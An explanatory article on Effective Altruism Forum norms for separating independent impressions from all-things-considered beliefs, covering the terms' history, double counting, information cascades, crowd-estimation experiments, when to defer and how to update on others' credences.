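# Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs: Effective Altruism Forum norms on deference

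## What independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs are

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and partly a research field, whose members try to work out from evidence and argument how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Many of them post research and debate on the EA Forum, a public website, often about questions on which nobody has solid data. People rely heavily on each other's opinions about such questions, and Forum writers use two terms to keep track of how much they are doing so.

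Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) gave the definitions that later Forum posts link to. An independent impression is what a person would believe about something without adjusting for other people's disagreement or for how trustworthy those people's judgement seems on the topic. An all-things-considered belief is what the person believes after making those adjustments. A person can state either as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, and the two credences may differ widely.

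An independent impression can take into account other people's reasons, as far as the person knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose a walker thinks a footbridge is safe and a passing engineer disagrees. If the engineer points to a crack in one of the supports, and the walker looks at it and starts to worry, the walker's impression has changed. If the engineer only says "I wouldn't cross it" and walks on, the walker's impression stays the same, because the bridge looks as sound as before. The walker's all-things-considered confidence that the bridge is safe should still drop, perhaps by a lot, because engineers tend to know about bridges. Giving weight to a view because the person who holds it is likely to know about the subject, and not because the argument is persuasive, is epistemic deference.

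Aird's definition concerns what someone *would* believe, whereas *Independent impression*, the EA Forum's wiki entry on the term, defines it as a belief formed through a process without deference. The two definitions give different results for anyone who heard what the experts think before considering the matter themselves. That person has no independent impression under the wiki's definition but does have one under Aird's, though they have to reconstruct it by guessing what they would have thought. Probably a good share of the impressions that people report are guesses of this kind.

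### Why move towards other people's views at all

The distinction matters only if other people's views should affect what we believe. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argued on the Forum that they should, and the core of its argument is a case about a tree.

Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers, meaning each is as likely as the other to be right about whether a tree is an oak. They share every consideration they have but still disagree, with Adam at a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak and Beatrice at 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree except these two credences and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favour either, so he averages their credences and arrives at 0.6. Lewis claims that if Adam and Beatrice had the same argument about ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging than by leaning towards one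 of them.

Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability. Adam may find the leaf shapes decisive and be baffled that Beatrice does not, but he is as likely to be missing something as she is. They have the same information, and the right credence given that information doesn't depend on who has it, so each of them should also move to 0.6.

Some arithmetic, which is not Lewis's, shows the gain. A credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it is not, so lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, an average of 0.20, while Oliver's 0.6 scores 0.16. If it is not an oak, Adam scores 0.64 and Beatrice 0.16, an average of 0.40, while Oliver scores 0.36. Either way, Oliver's score is 0.04 lower than the average of the other two. Adam or Beatrice will do better than Oliver on any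 single tree, but peers cannot tell beforehand which of them it will be.

Lewis argues that Adam can accept 0.6 without wasting what he knows about the leaves, because his 0.8 already takes them into account. The 0.8 is a very compressed summary of everything he thinks bears on the question. If he then raises the 0.6 slightly because the leaves look oak-like, he counts the leaves twice.

Lewis concedes in the notes that simple averaging is only approximately right, and gives a counterexample from the writer Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. You learn how the first landed, another person learns how the second landed, and each of you states a probability that both are heads. Both landed heads, so you each say 1/2. Averaging leaves you both at 1/2, but you should both move to 1, because anyone who had learned of a tail would have said 0. Each of you can therefore infer the other's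 observation from the probability they state. Adam and Beatrice have already pooled their observations, so the example is an objection to averaging as a general rule but not to moving to 0.6 in their case.

Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, describes a largely negative reception among philosophers for the wider idea, known as the Conciliatory View, that learning that a peer disagrees should significantly lower one's confidence. Some opponents think the view relies on false principles about evidence, and others think it violates true ones. Lewis holds a strong position, a form of epistemic modesty on which one's own opinion should count for no more than that of any equally reliable person. Aird's two terms don't require such a strong position. Even if a philosopher thinks Adam should move only from 0.8 to 0.75, Adam still has two numbers and has to decide what to do with each.

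### Aird's norms

In discussions, Aird tries to keep track of impressions separately from all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to be clear about which of the two is being reported. This is partly to avoid information cascades, in which people follow earlier opinions and their own evidence stops reaching the group. When making decisions, Aird tries to always use the all-things-considered belief. Some commenters objected to this rule.

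The post's example concerns existential risks, which are events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Aird's independent impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia (such as a stable worldwide authoritarian regime) could plausibly be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk seemed to agree, so Aird's all-things-considered belief moved "somewhat" towards the common view. Aird based research and career choices on that belief, but still sometimes reported the independent impression, reasoning that communities might otherwise end up "with overly certain and homogenous beliefs".

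Reporting an impression that experts reject can take courage, since the speaker may think it more likely wrong than right. Labelling it as an impression makes this easier. Saying "My independent impression is that dystopia is the bigger risk" commits Aird to much less than saying "Dystopia is the bigger risk". Aird wrote the post partly to have a page to link to whenever the phrase came up. In reply to a question in the comments, Aird said that whether to give the impression, the belief or both depends on the context, and that the main thing is to be willing to give either and to mark which it is.

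Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs may be harder to keep separate in one's own head than in writing. One commenter expected people to adopt someone else's view as part of their all-things-considered beliefs, lose track of where it came from, and later mistake it for their own impression. Another agreed that the separation is hard to maintain for long, and thought that people who are useful to the community mainly for their opinions should therefore focus mostly on how things work and to some extent ignore testimonial evidence (the fact that someone holds a view). Their beliefs would then be less useful for their own decisions. Everyone in this exchange, including Aird, was relying on introspection.

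### Where the terms came from

Aird did not claim that any of this was original. The idea goes back at least to April 2008 and Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about errors in human reasoning. According to *Independent impression*, Rolf Nelson complained in a comment there that he had no accepted term for what each member of a group thought before allowing for what the rest thought. Hal Finney (2008) responded the same day in *Naming beliefs*, asking readers for a name. He explained why a name would be useful by describing an old experiment in which a group guesses the number of beans in a jar. If people call out their guesses one after another, each guess after the first is influenced by the earlier ones, perhaps without the guesser realising. Guesses are independent, and more accurate on average, when people write them down instead.

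Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the blog's main writers, suggested "independent impression". Anna Salamon and others seconded it, but no consensus formed. Yudkowsky also proposed "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression", and the economist Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression".

A year later, in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk (2009) looked for habits that, like hand-washing, would limit the spread of something harmful, in this case inaccurate beliefs, while helping accurate ones spread, even when people can't tell which is which. One candidate was to pass on only what you have checked yourself. That would stop a group from believing things merely because its members believe them, but it would also limit everyone to the few claims they can check. Salamon and Rayhawk thought that separating impressions from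 beliefs could let people learn from others while avoiding circular evidence.

Their definition was narrower than Aird's, because their "individual impression" uses only evidence that the person has verified. Hanson (2009), in a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing*, liked this proposal best of those in the post but asked where the cut-off would fall, since evidence can be more or less indirect. For example, does a person have an impression or a belief if they have just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or if they vaguely remember looking it up long ago? Another reader pointed out that some languages distinguish more than two kinds of evidence. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, a verb takes one of four endings, depending on whether the speaker knows the thing directly, sensed it by some means other than sight, inferred it, or heard it from someone else.

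Hanson's objection is a serious problem for the 2009 definition. Hardly anyone has verified the size of the American economy, and an impression that couldn't draw on such figures would be of little use. Aird's version mostly avoids this problem because it excludes only the weight of other people's views on the question under discussion. Someone wondering whether a recession is coming can take the output figures on trust and still form an independent impression about the recession, though not about the figures. So whether trusting others counts as deference depends on the question, and when two questions are closely related, the boundary is still as blurred as Hanson said.

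According to *Independent impression*, few people used or discussed the concept for some years after that. Then in 2017 Katja Grace published several posts applying it, one of which proposed keeping track records of people's impressions as well as their beliefs. Grace reasoned that forming a good first judgement and combining many people's judgements may be different skills, which a single record wouldn't distinguish. People also tend to hide an impression that differs from their final belief, since they suspect it is wrong and would look worse for sharing it, so by default others mostly learn about beliefs. A track record is also meant to show how much weight a source deserves, which is easier to learn from the source's own judgement than from a blend of that judgement with everyone else's.

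A reply to Grace raised a difficulty about what such a record would contain. A forecaster may start at 20 per cent, expect someone else to say 60, and so record 40 as their impression. The more forecasters adjust their "impressions" in this way, the more accurate the record is likely to look, but past some point further adjustment makes it less useful.

Lewis's essay on modesty appeared that October and made the same distinction under the names "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". Lewis wanted it mainly to guard against double counting, which means treating opinions that rest on the same source as separate evidence. The essay also quotes the economist Scott Sumner on a second use. Sumner thought that economists should develop their own models independently of the consensus, like worker ants nudging the profession towards the truth, but that an economist who became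 dictator should carry out the consensus policy. Claire Zabel commented on the essay that the people she knew said "impressions" and "beliefs", which was less clunky. Aaron Gertler (2018), in *Share Impressions Before Credences*, tried "impression" and "credence" in a draft for an introductory page, but admitted in the comments that this was an odd use of "credence", which ordinarily covers both. Aird's longer labels, from three years later, avoid that confusion.

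### How the pair differs from inside view and outside view

Forum writers often say "inside view" when they mean an independent impression, which causes confusion because the term originally meant something else. Taking the inside view of a project originally meant forecasting from its particulars, while taking the outside view meant forecasting from how similar projects went. The wiki entry *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of a team designing a school curriculum, for whom the outside view is how long past teams took to design similar ones. The entry also describes a second usage, in which an inside view comes from individual reasoning alone and an outside view also takes into account what other reasoners concluded. Lewis's essay follows the second usage.

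A person can look up how long past teams took without deferring to anyone's opinion about the present team. When a commenter suggested calling the pair "inside beliefs" and "outside beliefs", Aird rejected the names partly because an independent impression can rest on an outside view, and the people who disagree with it may be relying on their inside views. Aird also thought "outside belief" would suggest a belief based only on other people's opinions, when an all-things-considered belief also takes one's own impression into account.

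A reply under Lewis's essay distinguished three things: what a person's model of the situation implies; the person's full private judgement, which adds outside-view reasoning and doubts about the model; and the belief that remains after weighing the views of peers. These can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. A forecaster studies the curriculum team's plan, which implies a 0.9 chance of finishing within two years. But she gives the plan only a 0.5 chance of being a good guide, and if it isn't, the record of past teams suggests a chance of 0.1. Her private judgement is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Then she learns that a colleague, whom she regards as a peer and who has seen the same material, says 0.3. If she splits the difference, as Lewis advises, she ends at 0.4.

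Her independent impression is the 0.5. People do sometimes offer the 0.9 under that name, or as their "inside view", and it is hard to know how to treat it. The LessWrong post *What's this probability you're reporting* describes a speaker who claims 90 per cent, is told that this is very confident for someone who might be wrong, and answers that the figure is only what the model gives. The post argues that the figure is problematic on most readings of that answer. For the curriculum forecaster, at least, 0.9 is not a belief of any kind, since she would refuse to bet at those odds even if nobody else had an opinion.

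## How unmarked deference distorts a group's estimate, and what to report instead

Most credences on the Forum are unlabelled. A reader who sees "0.6" can't tell whether it reflects only the writer's own assessment of the arguments or also takes other people's opinions into account. This matters when the reader combines several people's numbers. Lewis, who advises moving one's credences towards those of one's peers, admits that doing so can cause this problem, and illustrates it by adding a third person to the argument about the oak.

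Adam's impression is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Beatrice moves to 0.6, as Lewis recommends, but Adam stays at 0.8. Then Charlie, another peer, averages his own impression of 0.4 with the credences they now state and gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. The three impressions average only (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. Beatrice's 0.6 is already the average of her impression and Adam's, so Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time.

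The error gets worse in a larger group, as an extension of the example (not Lewis's) shows. Suppose nine people with impressions of 0.4 join Adam one at a time, and each averages their impression with every credence stated so far. The first two get 0.6, like Beatrice and Charlie. The third gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4, which is also 0.6, and so do the other six. A newcomer who averages all ten reports gets 0.62, although the ten impressions average 0.44, and will probably be impressed by how closely everyone agrees. All ten people now say that the tree is probably an oak, even though nine of them had the impression that it probably wasn't. Adam's impression has 55 per cent of the weight in the newcomer's estimate, when it should have 10 per cent.

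Adam has this influence only because he spoke first. If he had spoken last, the other nine would all have said 0.4, and he would have averaged his 0.8 with their reports to get 0.44, the right answer.

Charlie could have avoided the mistake if he had known that Beatrice reached 0.6 by averaging her own impression with Adam's 0.8. He could then have worked out that her impression was 0.4. Without knowing this, he couldn't tell whether 0.6 was itself her impression. Lewis calls it a "nigh-intractable challenge" to infer double counting from all-things-considered credences alone. One commenter on the essay compared the problem to herding among pollsters, who adjust their results towards other polls and so make the polling average less accurate.

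### Information cascades

Charlie mistakenly treated Beatrice's report as independent of Adam's, but a group can also lose information when everyone in it reasons correctly. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how this happens. In a simple version, people choose in turn between two options, A and B, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option two thirds of the time. They can see earlier choices but not earlier signals, and when the evidence is tied they follow their own signal.

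The first person follows their signal. So does the second, because if their signal disagrees with the first choice, the evidence is tied. The first two choices therefore reveal two signals. If both favour A, the third person chooses A even if their own signal favours B, because two signals outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and faces the same situation. Everyone after that also chooses A, and the group never uses any signal after the second.

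The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. Split signals cancel out, and the next two people start over. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong option is therefore (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. If 101 people voted on their own signals instead, the majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

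Following the crowd is still the right choice for each person, because someone who joins late is wrong a fifth of the time, compared with a third if they relied only on their own signal.

The model depends on people revealing only their choices. After two choices of A, a third person should have a credence of 2/3 in A if their own signal favours B, and 8/9 if it favours A. If they announced their credence, the fourth person could work out the signal, but only if they knew exactly what the third person had seen and how they had combined it. Forum readers don't know this about a stranger who reports a credence of 0.67. If the third person said "My own signal favours B, but I'm going with A", the fourth would know the signal directly, which is why *Independent impressions* gives cascades as a reason for labelling. The one-at-a-time order is artificial, but Richardson et al. (2025) point out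 that conversations, parliamentary votes and viral posts all involve some updating in sequence.

### What is good for the individual and what is good for the group

A commenter under Lewis's essay found a similar conflict between the individual and the group in a simulation, and posted a summary of the unpublished results. People take turns to estimate a cow's weight. Each has an observation of the cow that is noisy but right on average, and announces

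guess = D × (crowd average so far) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

where D is the degree of deference. At D = 0 people report only what they observed, and at D = 1 they only repeat the crowd.

The higher D is, the more slowly the crowd average approaches the true weight. It still gets there eventually unless D is 100 per cent, so this isn't a cascade. Yet individual guesses were most accurate when D was about 78 per cent, except perhaps over very long runs.

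Deference makes late guessers more accurate but the crowd average less accurate. The following figures are calculated from the formula and do not appear in the comment. If a single observation has a typical error of 1, then with no deference each guess also has an error of 1, and the average of 100 guesses has an error of 0.10. At 78 per cent deference, the error of the hundredth guess falls to 0.38, but the error of the average rises to 0.40. The first person's observation makes up 39 per cent of that average, instead of the 1 per cent it would have if all observations counted equally.

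The commenter also considered someone who cares only about being accurate. That person does best to repeat the crowd average, as long as the rest of the group defers less than about 78 per cent. The commenter saw this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Lewis concedes a version of this problem, that nobody would find new evidence if everyone only weighed up other people's views. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports an experiment that found the effect described in its title.

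The 78 per cent figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not advice for real discussions. When the commenter penalised errors by their square, the best level of deference fell to about 65 per cent, and when people could read the crowd average only imprecisely, it fell to about 45 per cent. The model also assumes that everyone is equally good at judging cows and that looking at the cow takes no time or effort. In practice, as the commenter noted, science would stop if every scientist had to redo all the experiments in the field. The model further assumes that nobody corrects for the deference in other people's guesses.

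The conflict goes away if people announce their observations separately from their guesses. The hundredth person could then average 100 observations and have an error of 0.10, as good as the crowd's. The commenter thought that tracking the difference between the two would remove "basically all the problems with deference", which seems right in this model.

### Experiments on crowds

These models assume that people treat each other's reports in a particular way. Experiments on how people actually treat them have had less bleak results.

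In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of 12. The students estimated the answers to six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, five times each. Between estimates, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's answers. They earned money for answers within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

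When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but their groups' collective estimates did not become significantly more accurate. The researchers also scored how centrally the truth lay among the 12 estimates, from 6 (exactly in the middle) to 0 (outside the whole range). Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point and made the students more confident.

This is the best-known evidence that social influence harms crowds, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. The collective error fell slightly under social influence. The paper also uses the identity that a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. For example, if two people guess 10 and 20 and the truth is 12, the average squared error is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34, the variance is 25, and the group's guess of 15 has a squared error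 of 9. So if the variance shrinks and the group's error stays about the same, the members' squared errors must shrink on average. The individual students gained from seeing other answers, as in the simulation. But the information available to an outsider got worse, because an outsider would see a narrow range of confident answers and might mistake it for strong evidence.

*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the Zurich result surprising, because earlier work on anonymous, repeated surveys had found that people became more accurate when they were shown statistics or arguments from the previous round.

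Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether a group's accuracy depends on who influences whom. They placed people in networks of 40 that were either decentralised, with influence spread evenly, or centralised, with central members dominating. Participants had three tries at each question and earned more for better answers, according to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without ‘Opinion Leaders’* (2017). The decentralised groups became more accurate, while the centralised groups became more likely to go wrong. Control groups, whose members saw nobody else's answers, did not improve.

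The decentralised groups must have improved because people with worse first answers moved further towards their neighbours' average than people with better ones. If everyone had moved equally far, the group's mean would have stayed where it was. This kind of deference adds information, because holding firm is a sign of knowing something. The group of ten under the oak is more like a centralised network, since Adam ends up with 55 per cent of the influence, and he holds firm because he is stubborn.

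In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 tasks, and found that the effect of concentrated influence depends on how the first estimates are spread. Groups did better with evenly spread influence when the first estimates formed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but better with concentrated influence when a few people gave extremely high answers, as happened in most of the tasks. A single extreme guess can badly distort a simple average, and influence from someone with a more typical estimate pulls the average back.

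A group can get most of that benefit without any deference by taking the median of the first estimates. The Zurich students' first guesses at Switzerland's population density had a mean of 2,644 people per square kilometre and a median of 130, while the true value was 184. Wild guesses are also a smaller problem for credences than for estimates of costs or dates, because a credence can't exceed 1.

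In all four experiments, participants gave private first estimates before seeing anyone else's. None compared labelled reports with unlabelled ones, so they support labelling only indirectly. They more directly support writing down your impression before you look at other people's. Even that may not keep first impressions fully independent. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that first estimates varied less among students who knew the others would see their answers, and suggested that people might feel uneasy about being far from the rest.

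### When independent impressions help little

Averaging impressions works when each adds some information. If one person has studied a question and says 0.9, and nine others know nothing about it and say 0.5, the average is 0.54. If the nine had deferred to the first person, the average would have been 0.9, which is more accurate if the expertise was real. Lewis compares asking a layperson as well as an expert to checking a sundial when you already have an atomic clock. It is better to let people who know nothing say so. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, experimenters paid participants for honestly answering "I am not sure", and those who started with that answer learned more from others than those who started confidently wrong.

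The same experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer, and groups easily got these wrong. Independence can't fix an error that most people make separately. People who don't defer to each other may also make similar errors because they read the same book and found it persuasive. In the standard formula, if each person's error has variance 1 and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the error of the average of n people has variance r + (1 − r)/n. If r is 0.5, this variance stays above 0.5 however many people are included, while the average of just two independent people has a variance of 0.5. The average of a thousand well-labelled impressions from readers of the same book could therefore be less accurate than the average of three from people who had read different books.

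Some readers also aren't trying to combine several people's estimates. A donor who asks a single researcher whether a charity works needs that researcher's best estimate, including whatever the researcher has learned from colleagues who disagree. Giving the donor only an independent impression would withhold useful evidence, and would also be misleading if it weren't labeled as one.

### Which credence to publish

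Lewis thinks the impression is usually the more helpful credence to publish, because others can combine it with their own, and that the all-things-considered credence is mostly for private use. Claire Zabel replied to the essay that it is best to state both, next best to state only the impression, and worst to state only the all-things-considered credence. She worried that calls for modesty would lose their nuance as they spread, and that people would end up stating only the all-things-considered credence. Lewis accepted that risk but thought most people in the wider world were too immodest for double counting to be a large problem yet. Aird was content with either credence as long as the speaker labels it.

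If all ten people under the oak publish their impressions, a reader can calculate 0.44. If they publish both credences, the reader can also see how far each person moved. If they follow Aird's norm and all choose to give labelled all-things-considered beliefs, the reader knows not to treat nine reports of 0.6 as nine independent opinions, but still can't recover the 0.44. Zabel's first option therefore seems best wherever readers will combine reports, although it takes more effort. The lone researcher advising a donor should put the all-things-considered belief first.

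Readers can also correct for deference if they know whom each person deferred to. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that people working on AI risk put too much into technical research, and too little into persuading everyone not to build artificial general intelligence, partly because so many deferred to the same people. It recommends that people say when they are deferring, not that they stop. For example, someone could write "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X". A reader who sees that from nine people can count it as roughly one opinion instead of nine.

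Keeping the all-things-considered belief private is harder than Lewis implies, because people see what others do as well as what they write. Another commenter gave the example of donations, which people in a growing movement read as signs of what the donor believes, even though they may look like private decisions. A donor who publishes an independent impression but gives according to an all-things-considered belief may therefore still cause double counting.

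Rob Bensinger's *EA should blurt* (2022) is about objections that people never state. Bensinger wrote it after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, but mainly to criticize a general habit of deferring too much. Bensinger asks people to say "wait, that doesn't make sense to me" about an idea or person they respect, even when they expect a good answer. Someone who keeps the objection to themselves never finds out what is wrong with it, and if people voice only agreement, everyone else sees a biased sample of the group's views. In the comments, Bensinger connected this to "deference cascades", in which people count the same evidence two or three times.

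A critic replied that most first impressions are wrong and that somebody has usually thought about the issue for longer, so more blurting would waste readers' time and make carefully checked work harder to find. The critic added that Bankman-Fried's main competitor had exposed him, and that this person was among the best informed on the subject and wasn't blurting. Bensinger suggested that commenters state at the top how sure they are and let the Forum's voting system sort the comments. This answers much of the complaint about wasted time. It doesn't show that blurting would have uncovered the fraud, but Bensinger said the case for blurting didn't depend on that.

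Another commenter thought the greater obstacle was money. EA funding comes from a few sources, so people censor themselves to fit what they imagine the funders like. Labeling an unpopular view "only my independent impression" makes it easier to withdraw, but offers little protection because funders can still read it.

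## When to defer and which belief to act on

Someone who publishes both their independent impression and their all-things-considered belief still has to decide how far other people's opinions should move the latter, and which of the two to act on. In a 2022 Forum post, Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to reconcile the arguments for and against deferring. He began by separating two things that people call "deferring".

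Deference can be epistemic or to authority. Epistemic deference means accepting someone else's view as true, as when a visitor asks a local where to get coffee or a patient takes a doctor's word. Deferring to authority means going along with a view because of a role or an agreement, without necessarily changing one's own belief. For example, someone helping a friend cook might cut the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way is better.

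Cotton-Barratt argues for epistemic deference on the grounds that, for most questions, we can find a person or group whose judgement would be better than ours if they also knew the facts we know. Deferring is therefore correct to the extent that we want an accurate judgement above all else and are willing to make the effort to find out what that better judgement is. This can take a lot of effort. For example, a careers adviser may be a better judge of jobs than a graduate, but knows nothing about the graduate's sick parent until the graduate explains.

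Often the conditions hold only in part, and then it may make sense to defer in part. Suppose someone prefers job X, but their friends and family overwhelmingly prefer job Y. That preference could tip the choice towards Y if the two jobs already looked close, but it might not be enough if X looked clearly better.

Cotton-Barratt recommends epistemic deference early in learning a subject that has agreed measures of progress, such as a branch of chemistry or riding a unicycle, ideally while staying curious about why the teacher might be right. Cotton-Barratt excludes cause prioritisation, which means deciding which of the world's problems to work on, because that field has no such measures. Deference also makes sense when a good answer is worth the effort of getting it and the person doesn't hope to master the topic. A person can also ask for advice without deferring, by letting it guide their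 thinking but still deciding based on the arguments.

### How deferring goes wrong

Deferring to the wrong person is an easier mistake to make than it sounds. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones were coming. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To choose between them, a layperson would have had to work out that the question was really about physics.

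Even the right person can give bad guidance if they and the person deferring to them exchange too little information. In Cotton-Barratt's example, Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah, but Sarah can't convey everything about her situation, or Aditi can't convey everything that the right decision involves. Sarah might then do better deciding for herself. In the extreme case, Sarah has only read an article by Aditi and does what she imagines Aditi would advise. This problem is more common with questions about what to do than with questions of fact, because the right action tends to depend on local details.

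Deferring can also slow down learning. A new grantmaker who copies a senior colleague's verdicts finds out how good the colleague's judgement is, but not how good their own would have been. Some deference can help learning, especially following advice about what to pay attention to, because someone who thinks a factor is unimportant may never look at it closely enough to discover the mistake.

People who forget why they believe something may not notice that they now know enough to stop deferring. They can also turn a working assumption into a belief. For example, an employee whose boss says to plan for a spring launch may come to expect one, partly because bosses often know more about such things. Status makes this worse, because junior people may adopt a respected person's opinions to be accepted, and that person may take their agreement as a sign of good judgement and reward it.

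Finally, many people in a group may defer to people who are also deferring. Someone at the end of a long chain can't easily question whoever formed the view, and can't tell how many people reached it separately. Updates also spread slowly, so if the originator cuts an estimate in half, people further down may repeat the old figure for months. Cotton-Barratt sees no good alternative to relying on such chains, since nobody can know whom to trust in every field, but worries less when a whole group openly defers to a single source, such as an expert report or a prediction market. It also helps if a few people shorten the chain by looking into the topic themselves.

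### Open authority and pressure to agree

Cotton-Barratt wants people to defer deliberately, know which kind of deference they are using, and tell the person they are deferring to. An employee could say "I'm doing X because you told me to, but Y looks better to me." The boss may accept this or realise that the employee can't do X well without understanding the reasons for it. Leaders should likewise say when they want people to follow a plan regardless of their own views, and when they don't.

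EA members value thinking for oneself, and Cotton-Barratt thinks this makes them too reluctant to ask for deference to authority. Large projects need some way to coordinate people. If leaders won't openly ask for deference, they will instead press everyone to believe in the plan, which coordinates people less well and harms their thinking more. Employees who openly defer can carry out a plan they think is mistaken. They may lose their independent impression altogether if they have to believe in the plan to belong. Cotton-Barratt would therefore like more people to be happy helping with an agenda they only partly endorse, but doesn't want every job in EA to be like this.

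One commenter found the post chilling. Large sums of money were arriving in EA and its central organisations seemed to be pushing one set of priorities, so a call to defer to authority sounded like a call to obey the leaders. Cotton-Barratt answered that the distinction was meant to reduce this danger, and tentatively favoured slightly less deference overall. Others thought the label was the problem, and some preferred "delegating choices". The critic was more worried about epistemic deference. People would listen to a case for measuring wellbeing differently, say they could think of no objection, and then defer to the charity evaluator GiveWell anyway.

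The argument for open authority assumes that leaders who can give instructions will stop pressing people to agree. But they could do both. Cotton-Barratt concedes in a note that this might coordinate people better than instructions alone, but guesses that the gain wouldn't be worth the damage. Neither side offered evidence beyond its own experience.

### Weighing an opinion without averaging

Emrik, a Forum user, showed in a comment on Joey's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) that giving weight to an opinion does not always mean moving towards it.

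In the example, two people start with odds of 1:6 that a hypothesis is true, meaning one chance that it is true for every six that it is false (a credence of 1/7, or about 0.14). One of them, the reader, finds evidence that raises the odds to 2:1 (a credence of 0.67). The other has been looking for evidence elsewhere and reports odds of 1:2 (0.33). Averaging the two credences would lower the reader's to 0.5.

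But the other person's odds have risen from 1:6 to 1:2, so they must have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3:1, meaning that it was three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The reader should therefore triple their own odds too, from 2:1 to 6:1, a credence of 0.86. Learning the other person's credence should make the reader more confident that the hypothesis is true, even though the other person still thinks it is probably false.

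How far the same report should move the reader depends on the odds both people started from. If both had started at 1:2, the other person's evidence would on balance have changed nothing, and the reader should stay at 2:1. If both had started at 1:1, that evidence would have halved the odds, and the reader should fall to 1:1, the same result as averaging.

Emrik's calculation requires that the other person is as rational as the reader, started from the same odds and hasn't seen the reader's evidence. The two sets of evidence must also be independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true, seeing one set wouldn't help us predict the other. Two laboratories testing separate samples might come close to this, but two doctors reading the same X-ray would not. If the reader already had the evidence that tripled the other person's odds, the reader should stay at 2:1, because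 moving to 6:1 would count that evidence twice.

In the oak tree example, Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should meet in the middle even if they can't talk and only learn each other's credences. But Emrik's example shows that if they have seen different things, meeting in the middle can move a credence in the wrong direction. The advice is safer in Lewis's original case, where they have already shared their evidence and have none left to combine.

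Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, proposed a rule for use without knowing exactly how reliable a peer is. If two people have credences p and q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

which amounts to multiplying their odds. Suppose two people are sorting chicks by sex, and their credences that one is male are 0.7 and 0.9. The rule takes both to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. The philosophers call it synergy when opinions support each other in this way and justify more confidence than anyone had before. An average can never do this, because it always lies between the credences that went into it. Repeated averaging also depends on the order in which a person meets their peers. Someone at 0.8 who splits the difference with a peer at 0.4 and then with one at 0.2 ends at 0.4, but would end at 0.45 if they met the same peers in the reverse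 order.

The simple rule treats 0.5 as the starting point, so it goes wrong when people share background knowledge. A reader of a Forum summary pointed out that, under this rule, two people who both think a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six would move to 1/26. Emrik's method gives the right answer because neither person has moved from the shared starting odds of 1:5, so neither has evidence to pass on. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule only as a heuristic and give modified versions for cases like this.

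Forum readers rarely know a stranger's prior or which evidence they share with that person, so they can seldom do Emrik's calculation. They can at least ask "What changed your mind, and by how much?", which will often be more useful than asking for a credence.

### Acting on an independent impression

Aird's rule was to base decisions on all-things-considered beliefs. In the comments on *Independent impressions*, the user xccf gave three arguments for using independent impressions to guide research and career choices instead.

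One argument for acting on independent impressions is about how the community divides its work. If everyone follows their own impression, the share of people working on each problem will roughly match the share who think it matters most, and that spread of views is a decent first guess at what the community should believe. If everyone acts on a similar all-things-considered belief, too many may work on whatever seems most likely to matter. Suppose 60 people in 100 have the impression that problem A is the most important and 40 favour problem B. Forty people would work on B if everyone acted on their impressions, but there might be none if everyone deferred to the majority.

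The second argument is that people know their own reasons in more detail. Someone who acts on another person's view may later talk to that person and find that the view, properly understood, didn't support what they did. The third is that work feels more worthwhile, and so more motivating, to people who can see for themselves how it might help.

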